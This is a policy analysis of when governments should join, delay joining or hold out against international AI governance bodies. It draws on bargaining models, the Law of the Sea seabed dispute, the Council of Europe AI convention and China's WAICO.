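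In Fearon's example, each state is worse off by 5 a year without an agreement, and winning is worth 1 a year more than losing. At a 10% discount rate, the two states settle within a year about 63% of the time, even under the slowest pattern of bargaining the model allows. The average delay under his formula is one year. At a 5% discount rate, the average delay doubles, and the chance of settling in the first year drops to about 39%.

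The state that suffers less from having no agreement tends to win, since it can hold out longer. Usually neither side knows how much the other is suffering, so a long refusal is evidence that the refusing state is suffering little. In a second version of the model, each state knows only its own yearly loss from having no agreement, which lies between 1 and 2. At a 10% discount rate, a state with a loss of 2 gives in at once, one with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a loss of 1.1 holds out for about seventeen.

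If this argument is right, founders could reduce resistance by having the first charter expire or come up for real renegotiation after three years, for example, because governments would then gain less from fighting over the opening terms. The review due by 2028 makes the UN panel and Global Dialogue easier to accept for this reason. Fearon also observed that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement that nobody expects to be enforceable, and that vague commitments are a likely result. Governments that agree quickly on a declaration about AI may not expect it to constrain them.

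The model allows only two versions of the agreement, whereas real negotiators can compromise between them. Fearon conceded that bargaining theory has no clear answer when they can. The standard models predict immediate agreement if the states know each other's costs, but if they don't, some solutions still involve long standoffs and others do not. He also noted that talks can drag on because the subject is complicated, because scientists disagree, or because a government needs time to build support at home. In his model, either state can block everything, but an oversight body with dozens of prospective members may be able to start without an objector, which weakens the objector's position.

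### A two-period comparison

A small calculation, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, can illustrate when waiting makes sense. A government can join a body with flawed terms now or wait one period. In the second period the members may have repaired the terms, and a government that waited joins only if they have.

Value of joining now: 2b + p_in·g − l

Value of waiting: p_out·(b + g − e) − d

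| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of membership in each period | 2 |
| g | Extra benefit in the second period if members repair the terms | 6 |
| p_in | Chance of repair if the government joins now | 0.1 |
| p_out | Chance of repair if it waits | 0.5 or 0.05 |
| l | Legitimation cost: the harm done when its membership makes defective rules look acceptable or harder to replace | 3 |
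| e | Late-entry charge, such as extra concessions | 1 |
| d | Loss from being left out | 0 or 2 |

A government that joins now receives the basic benefit of 2 in each of the two periods, for a total of 4. It also has a 10% chance of gaining 6 from repair, worth 0.6 on average, and loses 3 through legitimation. Joining is therefore worth 4 + 0.6 − 3 = 1.6. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period. If the terms improve, it joins in the second and receives 2 + 6 − 1 = 7.

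| Situation | Joining now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal gives an even chance of repair (p_out = 0.5, d = 0) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Refusal has little effect (p_out = 0.05, d = 0) | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Even chance of repair, but exclusion hurts (p_out = 0.5, d = 2) | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The first and second rows differ only in the chance that refusal works. With these numbers, waiting is better if that chance is above about 23%. The most important factor is how much staying out raises the chance of repair. In the second row, repair is less likely if the government waits than if it joins, so a larger gain from repair would make waiting even worse by comparison. Even a government that cares deeply about a defect may have no reason to refuse if nobody will fix the defect to bring it in.

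The third row reverses the result again because an objector that is left out now loses something, such as access to advanced chips, warnings about AI incidents or members' markets. With an even chance of repair, a loss of 1.9 makes the two choices equal. Founders have what political scientists call go-it-alone power if they can inflict such a loss by creating the body without the objector.

The case for waiting also depends heavily on the legitimation cost, which is probably the hardest number to estimate. If refusal has an even chance of success, waiting is better only if that cost is above 1.1. At zero cost, joining would be worth 4.6 and would be the better choice. The state's size matters too. A small state adds little legitimacy to a body, so it does little harm by joining, but its refusal also puts little pressure on the sponsors. A government whose membership would make bad rules much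 more respectable is usually also one that the sponsors would make concessions to recruit.

### What the calculation leaves out

Outsiders receive nothing in the formula, but in practice they may benefit from a body's work. If members reduce the risk of a dangerous AI system, everyone else is safer too. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review decades of research on the same problem in pollution treaties in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. In the early models only two or three countries join, because each prefers to let the others pay for cleaner air. A government free-riding in this way may complain about the terms even though no change to them would persuade it to join, and sponsors may find it hard to tell this from a sincere objection.

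The formula also holds other governments' decisions fixed, but one refusal could encourage others, which might win concessions from the sponsors or end the project. Grabisch and colleagues instead model membership as a sequence in which countries enter or leave one at a time until none wants to switch. They also find that charging countries for leaving can produce a larger stable group. The two-period calculation doesn't include exit, so it slightly undervalues joining for a government that could leave if attempts to repair the terms failed.

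Finally, the formula assumes that the government will join if the body is repaired and stay out if it isn't. If the sponsors expect it to join in the second period either way, they have no reason to concede anything. In the example, joining the unrepaired body late would bring 2, minus the entry charge of 1 and some legitimation cost, so the threat to stay out is believable only if the legitimation cost exceeds 1. A government may also ask for repairs, get them and stay out anyway, leaving the sponsors with weaker rules and no new member, as happened with the United States and the Law of the Sea treaty.

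### The seabed rules of 1982

Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea at a conference that ran from 1973 to 1982. The convention sets how far from the coast a country's waters extend, gives coastal states control of resources out to 200 nautical miles, and protects the passage of ships and aircraft. Most governments, including the US government, liked these parts.

The dispute concerned Part XI, which covered mining the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where there are lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel and other metals. The General Assembly had declared this area the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970. Developing countries feared that a few Western companies would take the minerals, and countries with mines on land worried about falling prices. Part XI therefore set up an International Seabed Authority to issue mining contracts, along with the Authority's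 own mining company, the Enterprise. It required private miners to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, limited seabed metal production, and required member states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

The conference adopted the treaty on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). Most of industrial Western Europe abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. President Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign. In his statement, held by the Reagan Library (1982), he pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of contributions to the UN.

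Anderson, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, recalls in *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1995) that Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. Most other industrial states signed but put off ratification. Developing countries ratified slowly. The treaty needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and Iceland was the only developed country among the first fifty to ratify. Meanwhile the commission preparing the new Authority made no progress on the disputed rules.

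### What the industrial states obtained

In 1989 the Group of 77 offered to discuss the treaty without preconditions. The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations the following year. The consultations started from a list of the industrial countries' objections, and in August 1993 a small group of negotiators from both sides produced the draft that led to a settlement, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The table compares the 1982 rules with the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

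| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Private miners had to transfer it | No compulsory transfer; buyers seek it on commercial terms, with governments' cooperation if that fails |
| Production | Limits and production permits | No limits; world trade rules on subsidies apply |
| Voting in the 36-member Council | Two-thirds or three-quarters on many questions, consensus on some | Two-thirds, but a majority in any one of four groups of states can block; consensus still needed on some questions |
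| Seats | None guaranteed to the United States | One for the state with the largest economy when the treaty entered into force |
| Amendments | A review conference could impose them on a state without its consent | Review conference provisions dropped |
| The Enterprise | Members had to fund its first mine | No duty to fund it; it must begin with joint ventures |

The change in voting was perhaps the most valuable. The Agreement divides the Council into groups called chambers, including one of four large consumers or importers of the metals and one of four states with large investments in seabed mining. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, expected industrial states to control both. Three votes in either chamber can block a decision, so three industrial states could stop something the other 33 members wanted. Only the United States met the description in the clause on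 seats, though the clause does not name it.

Oxman compared each of the Reagan administration's objections with the new text and concluded that the Agreement "substantially accommodates" them. The American demands had gone well beyond technology and voting, and the negotiators met most of the others too. For instance, they halved the application fee to $250,000 and dropped a $1 million annual fee.

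The form of the settlement helped the other side accept it. States that had already ratified the treaty opposed renegotiating Part XI, so the drafters left its wording alone and wrote a separate agreement on its "implementation". Anderson explains that this word avoided the idea of renegotiation. The drafters also reaffirmed the principle of common heritage. But where the two texts conflict, the new one prevails, and any state that has ratified the treaty since then has automatically accepted the changes. A government holding out against an AI body could similarly look for wording that lets the founders give way without admitting it.

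### Why the terms moved

The refusal worked partly because the Authority needed the absent states, which had the mining companies, the technology and most of the money. Anderson notes that the first sixty countries to ratify paid only a small part of the UN's budget and would have had to support a new international organisation by themselves.

The industrial states, by contrast, lost little by waiting. Reagan acknowledged in his statement that demand did not yet justify commercial mining, so American companies were losing little business. The United States could also get many of the treaty's other benefits without joining. It followed the rules on traditional uses of the ocean and claimed its own 200-mile zone, which no foreign nation has challenged, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years*. In the two-period comparison, the loss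 from being left out was close to zero, and the government received part of the benefit from outside.

Still, the refusal alone achieved nothing visible for seven years. By the time talks began, the Cold War was ending and many developing countries had turned towards market economics, which made production limits and a state-backed mining company less attractive to them as well. Oxman and Anderson both give these changes a good deal of weight. The industrial states might therefore have got some of what they wanted even as members, but it would have been harder, because the 1982 text scheduled its review conference for fifteen years after commercial mining began, and mining had still not begun in 1994. The change in economic thinking probably explains the timing of the new terms, and the absence of the countries with the money helps explain why the terms changed so much.

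A deadline then hurried both sides along. Oxman reports that the talks became more urgent in 1993, when negotiators realised that the sixtieth ratification was near. Developing countries were about to get an Authority without its main funders. Industrial states risked having the original rules take effect, and those rules might become harder to replace the longer they operated. The State Department's report, printed with the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), warned that unless the Agreement was applied provisionally, the treaty would take effect with its objectionable provisions unchanged. Fearon's model treats the harm from delay as constant, but the same reasoning implies that standoffs are likelier to end when that harm suddenly increases. A government holding out against an AI body should know when its founding treaty will enter into force, since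 the best offer may come shortly before then.

### The empty American seat

President Clinton sent the treaty and the Agreement to the Senate on 7 October 1994 and wrote that the changes met the United States' objections. Approval needs two thirds of the senators voting. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time, and the United States has not joined. The Agreement let a state be a provisional member of the Authority while it completed ratification, but only until 16 November 1998. Since then the United States has been unable to use the seat that the negotiators designed for it.

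One explanation is that Reagan always had objections beyond those he published. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Five months earlier he had promised to support ratification if the negotiators met six objectives, all to do with the seabed. The Heritage Foundation campaigned against the treaty and treats the diary as proof that he would have rejected any version. The entry may equally show that his position hardened after the conference turned down American proposals that spring. Either way, by July negotiators relying on his public statement could not have known that meeting the six objectives might not be enough.

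The other explanation is that the United States had become comfortable outside the treaty. Opponents in Washington argued that most of it only repeated rights that countries already had under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through long practice. If that is right, the US had little left to gain by joining. A good alternative to joining thus helps a government obtain better terms, but also makes it less likely to join once it has them.

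In return for their concessions, the developing countries did get the major industrial states apart from the United States to join over the following years, and the treaty now has about 170 parties. To make sure the concessions would bring in a fair number of the countries that had asked for them, the negotiators required forty states to accept the Agreement before it could enter into force. At least seven of the forty had to have invested in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. These conditions could be met without the United States, the most important of the countries that had asked for concessions. If too few states ratified, provisional application would end in November 1998. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, according to InforMEA's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*.

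### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Its parties promise, among other things, to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and to provide for transparency and oversight. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the talks lasted two years and included the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States. The United States could therefore help write the treaty while remaining free not to join it.

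An early draft of the treaty, from 2023, covered both public bodies and private companies. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, resisted this.

The compromise is in Article 3. The treaty's principles and obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks and declares how it will do so. It can apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define. For example, the treaty's rules apply to a public hospital that uses AI to screen job applicants, but a state that has chosen the looser option decides for itself what to do about a private bank using the same software. A party can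 change its choice later.

Under Article 3, parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

Negotiators made the first concession, a weaker rule on companies, largely to keep the United States and its allies in the treaty. The EU had little other reason to accept it, since its own AI Act already regulates companies. The second concession, on national security, is harder to attribute to American pressure, because European governments guard their control over it too and the AI Act itself exempts it. It is also hard to establish exactly who demanded what, because negotiators drafted the text in a group that excluded campaigners, as the American delegation had requested.

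Critics objected to both concessions. Around a hundred civil society organisations and experts signed an open letter before the final session, asking negotiators not to let companies and security agencies avoid the treaty's obligations. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the text was too general and opposed limiting it to public bodies. When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had taken part in the process, said its principles were too broad and had too many caveats to be enforced reliably. She also criticised the lower standard for companies.

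Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, defended the result as a global treaty that would make sure AI respects people's rights. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the treaty's flexibility because states could fit their measures to their own legal systems. Even the looser option creates a legal duty to deal with the risks from private AI, and American companies develop many of the leading models. A stricter treaty without the United States would have placed no duty on the government with authority over those companies. But this counts in the treaty's favour only if the United States ratifies, and even then a duty that each party defines for itself may not change much.

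The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three parties that have so far declared how they will treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The compromise has therefore not stopped willing governments from covering companies, but for the EU the treaty mostly restates what EU law already required.

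### Signatures without ratifications

In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all the G7 countries as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately and take part only through the EU.

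Only the EU has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026. In August 2026, Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, pointed out that no state had ratified the convention and that fewer than half of those eligible had signed it.

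The treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If EU countries leave ratification to the Union, all three will have to come from the 19 Council members outside the EU. A waiting period of at least three months then follows. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the first days of December 2026, the treaty could not have entered into force before April 2027.

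The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI and looks very unlikely to ratify. The concession on companies has so far gained the EU an American signature with little practical effect. It may still prove worthwhile if Britain, Canada and Japan ratify, since they wanted the same flexibility.

The two treaties are encouraging for only some governments with complaints about an AI body. In both, the objectors included the United States and other rich countries, and they mostly asked for fewer duties, a request sponsors can grant by deleting a clause. A government that wants stricter rules is in a weaker position, because its absence removes a vote for them and relieves the others of pressure to adopt them. A small state's position is weaker still unless it can persuade others to refuse with it, as the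 Group of 77 did over the UN panel.

Sponsors can also protect themselves better than the Council of Europe did. The seabed negotiators made their concessions depend on ratification by a minimum number of the countries that had sought those concessions. The AI convention has no such condition, so every party can use its looser rule on companies even if the United States never ratifies. A new body's founders could write an exemption that lapses unless the governments that asked for it ratify by a fixed date.

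## When the body goes ahead without the objectors

Sponsors who can manage without an objector may create the body anyway. The objector must then either join a body it dislikes or stay out, and both options can leave it worse off than before. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 without the United States or its main allies. By August, officials in Washington were drafting a warning that countries could not belong both to rival initiatives and to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition.

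### Gruber's go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber offered an explanation for why governments join international institutions that seem to leave them worse off. Some groups of states can benefit from cooperating without anyone else, which he called go-it-alone power. Once such a group creates an institution, other governments can no longer choose to have none. A government that would have preferred that will still join if staying out would be worse than joining. The usual explanations had been that such governments must secretly expect to gain, or that a stronger state has forced them to join.

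Suppose a government's position is worth 0 before the body exists, −1 if it joins, because the terms are bad, and −3 if it is excluded. The government would prevent the body from starting if it could. Once the body exists, the government joins because −1 is better than −3, but it is still worse off than before. Nobody needs to have threatened it, and the founders may not have cared much whether it joined. Someone who saw only the decision to join could easily conclude that the government liked the terms, so a long list of members is weak evidence that a body's rules are fair.

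Going ahead without the objectors can work only if the founders are better off cooperating among themselves even when nobody else joins, and if their cooperation harms those left out. The developing countries that ratified the Law of the Sea treaty met neither condition, because they needed Western money and mining companies, and the United States lost very little by staying out. Pollution treaties also fail the second condition, since they don't harm outsiders.

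The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) is one of Gruber's main cases. Canada and the United States signed a free-trade agreement in January 1988. It gave Canadian exporters an advantage in the market that bought most of Mexico's exports, and it gave companies supplying American customers a new reason to build factories in Canada. In Gruber's account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred that Canada and the United States had no such agreement. They could not undo it, and in 1990 President Carlos Salinas asked the United States for a free-trade agreement with Mexico.

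That put Canada in much the same position. It traded little with Mexico and would have preferred not to share its privileged access to the US market. But if the United States signed a separate agreement with Mexico, it would be the only country with free access to both of its neighbours, which would give investors a reason to invest there. Canada joined the talks in 1991, and NAFTA took effect in January 1994.

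Gruber found the same pattern in the European Monetary System, which linked the exchange rates of European Community members from 1979. France and West Germany were ready to proceed alone. Italy, with higher inflation and a weaker currency, had good reason to prefer looser arrangements but joined anyway. Its reluctance won it a wider band, which let the lira move 6% on either side of the agreed rate when most members were allowed 2.25%. Britain kept the pound out of the exchange-rate mechanism until 1990. So even a body with real go-it-alone power doesn't bring in everyone, and it may still give a reluctant state easier terms when it doesn't strictly need that state to join.

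Another plausible explanation is that Mexico joined mainly for the benefits. Salinas wanted to attract foreign capital and make his market reforms hard for a successor to reverse, and a treaty with the United States would help with both. This is hard to distinguish from Gruber's explanation, that Mexico joined to escape a loss. Gruber's depends on what a government would have chosen in a situation that no longer existed, and governments seldom say publicly that they wish an agreement they are about to sign had never been proposed.

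Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking would suggest they stay out. He disagreed with Gruber about why states had become less inclined to "balance", or combine against a stronger power, and why international institutions had become stronger and more numerous.

This dispute matters more for AI than it did for North American trade. In 1990, Mexico had no rival bloc of comparable value to turn to. Today, a government that dislikes the terms of a Chinese-led AI body can seek help from an American-led one, or vice versa. A second sponsor reduces the harm of exclusion by the first, provided governments remain free to switch or join both.

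### What WAICO's founding text provides

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), though its agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article.

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have access to AI and those that don't, and to deal collectively with AI's risks. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI, as with the UN panel and Dialogue. It also lists WAICO's activities. Much of this is practical help, such as a platform to match what some members can supply with what others need, training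 and other capacity-building, and joint scientific work, including on open-source systems.

A more far-reaching function is for members to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". If they do this seriously, companies from non-member countries may have to adapt their products to standards their own governments had no part in writing. Magliveras thinks WAICO could even produce binding principles without another treaty. But none of the listed functions involves inspecting developers or checking members' compliance, so little in the text would reassure a government worried about dangerous frontier systems.

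The agreement creates only two bodies, a Secretariat and a Council that takes the decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement doesn't define the chairperson's powers. It leaves such matters to rules of procedure that the Council has yet to write. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies. The first members will therefore have the kind of procedural influence that shaped the early GATT.

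At least two thirds of the members must attend, and they decide by consensus. If they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20 (two thirds of 29 is 19.3). If only 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes (two thirds of 20 is 13.3), rather than the 13 that Magliveras calculates.

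| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With 38 members, 18 (47%) could thus adopt a decision against the wishes of everyone else present. Each member has one vote, so China has no more formal voting power than Dominica. A coalition of 13 could block any proposal by attending and voting no, or by staying away together, since the remaining 25 members are too few for a quorum. But a single dissatisfied member that stays away only makes the majority easier to reach.

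Abstentions lower the threshold further if, as is usual, the Council does not count them as votes. Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members could take decisions with only one in favour, which could happen if two attended and one abstained. If both voted, both would have to agree.

The three-member case matters because Article 15 brings the agreement into force after only three ratifications, whereas the Law of the Sea treaty needed sixty. China can start the organisation with two partners, so the other signatories lack the leverage they would have if it could not exist without them. This is about as clear a case of Gruber's first condition as a founding text can provide.

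It also means that ratifying early could count for more than signing early. If Laos and Pakistan were the next two to ratify, they and China could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first scale of contributions before the other signatories ratified. China may well prefer to wait for a fuller Council, since rules written by three governments would make the organisation look like a Chinese project, but the provisions that Magliveras describes don't require it to. He also sees a danger for China in going ahead, because the organisation's future would be in doubt if more ratifications did not follow.

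Under Article 9, the Council will set each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, sorts countries into ten classes, with an additional class for the least developed. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. A finance ministry can use its country's class to roughly estimate its relative share, but it can't calculate the amount owed until the Council adopts a budget.

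WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from cooperative projects. An AI developer could therefore help fund the organisation that coordinates rules for its products. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's purposes, but refusing them would leave the Council itself short of money. A founder could do something about this defect, for instance by proposing a cap on company donations when the members draft the financial regulations.

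WAICO's terms of entry and exit are mild. Membership is open to all states, the text sets no criteria, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, though it still owes any unpaid contributions. The lack of criteria does not guarantee latecomers easy entry, since the WTO's accession article lists none either. WAICO's Council currently has nothing comparable to market access to offer applicants. If it ever does, the article as Magliveras describes it would not obviously stop members from demanding concessions in return.

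### From 29 signatories to 38

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Most of the countries named in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sent deputy prime ministers or senior economic officials. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia and Cameroon also signed. Guterres attended the ceremony and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports.

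Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica's signature on 30 July and those of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania the next day. Several signed through their ambassadors or an acting head of mission in China. One more country brought the total to 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

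China's Foreign Ministry calls all 38 members founding members, so a government that missed the ceremony lost no status by signing a fortnight later. That seems sensible for a sponsor seeking members, but it also reduces the pressure to sign quickly that a fixed cut-off would create. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* described the organisation as still finalising its leadership and governance after the eight later signatories had joined, so they had not missed the most important decisions either.

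The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, according to the text of the decision carried by Xinhua. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first country to ratify. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would work to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation for the Global South, the business news service Yicai reported. No second ratification appears to have followed by early December. If none has, WAICO does not yet legally exist, and 37 of its 38 founders have accepted almost no obligations.

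Joining early has placed very few formal obligations on those governments. They owe no contributions and can still decline to ratify. The risks so far have been political, chiefly the reaction in Washington and, as critics of the organisation argue, the appearance of endorsing a Chinese model of governance.

### How much exclusion from WAICO would hurt

China has shown that it can go ahead without the objectors. It is less clear that this makes the objectors worse off, as Gruber's second condition requires. Training programmes and a matching platform help members without taking anything away from a country that does not want them. Outsiders can download China's open-weight models just as members can.

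The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper, reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models. If Beijing imposed them but exempted WAICO members, outsiders would lose access they have today, and even a government with serious objections might join to get it back. There is no evidence that Beijing plans to link access to membership, but a government deciding whether to stay out should watch for such a link more closely than it watches the number of signatures.

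Standards lead to the same result more slowly. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* suggests that WAICO could lower some companies' costs of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards and wider access to technology. A company in a non-member country benefits too if those standards match the ones it already follows. But if they favour the technical choices of Chinese suppliers, the company has to pay for a second version of its product or give up some customers, and its government has no vote on the standards.

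WAICO might also affect outsiders through the UN. Magliveras asks how the Global Dialogue could ignore the organisation if it had produced rules while the UN had not. A text that thirty-eight governments had already agreed on would at least give UN negotiators a place to start. This is speculative, since WAICO has produced no rules and its members disagree about a good deal. Brazil and Russia, for example, have very different views on how a state should treat online speech. Because WAICO normally works by consensus, its members may find it as hard to agree on anything demanding as countries do at the UN.

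Most signatories so far probably joined because WAICO offered them something and required little in return, a more ordinary reason than the one in Gruber's theory. The threat of exclusion has come mainly from the other side.

### Why four governments joined or stayed away

Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed for the country. Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, describes membership as a route to training, infrastructure and a bigger role in AI governance. This description is the journalist's, not a quoted government position, though it fits the organisation's stated functions. Analysts told Yuniar that the decision might limit Indonesia's access to American models and other proprietary technology.

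They also pointed to a recent trade agreement with the United States, under which Indonesia must consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. WAICO's agreement, as Magliveras describes it, contains no market-access commitments, so Indonesia could reasonably argue that it is not a trade pact. WAICO's role in coordinating technical standards weakens that argument, because standards can work as trade barriers. Even if the duty to consult applies, it would give Washington a chance to object and perhaps to bargain, but would not by itself forbid Indonesia to join.

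Kazakhstan's president explained himself more openly. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai, said he appreciated China's leadership in creating the organisation, and predicted that it could become a leading international institution for AI, according to KBC. Some of this may have been courtesy to the host. But his deputy prime minister for AI had signed the agreement the day before, only a month after Washington announced Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica. The government evidently saw no contradiction, or thought it could accept one.

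India is the most notable large developing country that has not joined. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons. It argues that staying out could isolate India and reduce its influence over AI norms, especially as many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies have joined and India was preparing to host the group's summit. The Indian government does not appear to have given its reasons, and both the suggested motives and the predicted isolation are one commentator's judgement.

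The prediction of isolation seems too strong. India belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which it has co-chaired, and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. Its market and software industry are also large enough that a body formed without India would have reason to admit it later on good terms. A small country without those advantages could not rely on the same treatment. India does give up a say in WAICO's first rules. If WAICO becomes the main channel for technical help to poorer countries, India would also have less influence over those countries, which it likes to speak for.

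Singapore has said equally little in public. The Business Times counted five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) at the July ceremony: Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. It attributed the different choices to each country's development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners, rather than to the region dividing into camps. This is again an outsider's interpretation, but it gained some support two weeks later when Brunei and Vietnam, which the newspaper had listed among the absentees, also signed, bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members.

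Singapore may have found the offer less attractive than Indonesia did. It needs little help with basic AI skills or infrastructure, and it already shapes rules elsewhere, including as a co-chair of the Global Partnership this year. Its companies and data centres also depend heavily on American technology. These are plausible reasons for its absence, but they do not show what its ministers thought.

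India and Singapore have also signed the Pax Silica declaration, so they had something specific to lose if Washington objected, even before anyone drafted a letter saying so.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies that AI depends on, including semiconductors and critical minerals. According to The Citizen, the initiative aims to push allies and partners towards joint projects and export controls and to reduce their reliance on adversaries, and it gives members access to shared investment opportunities. Pax Silica does not set safety standards or oversee developers, so it is not a substitute for an oversight body, but Washington may make membership in it a condition of joining one.

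The State Department's draft letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, a looser document. They include Pax Silica's members and other countries that have declared a wish to cooperate with Washington on AI. The draft says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and urges governments to "choose deliberately". It adds that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

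The draft doesn't name China or WAICO, and its wording is open to argument. A government could point out that WAICO is about cooperation and standards while Pax Silica is about supply chains, so the two hardly duplicate each other. According to Magliveras, WAICO's text also doesn't require members to buy Chinese chips or share minerals with China, and the organisation is expected to cooperate with others. On a literal reading, a country could keep both memberships. But the official who spoke to Reuters said it was difficult to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one system while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. Washington would decide whether two sets of expectations conflict, and the text of the agreements might not matter much.

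It is unclear whether the United States ever sent the letter. The draft Reuters saw was undated, and Reuters could not determine when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would stifle AI progress.

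Kazakhstan was the obvious target because it was the only country Reuters knew to have joined both initiatives. Its embassy did not respond to Reuters, and there has been no public sign since that Kazakhstan has given up either membership. China's Foreign Ministry was still counting 38 founding members in November, which suggests that no signatory had withdrawn by then. Kazakhstan may have received private assurances, or Washington may have dropped the matter. Or perhaps neither government has had to decide yet, because WAICO is not in force.

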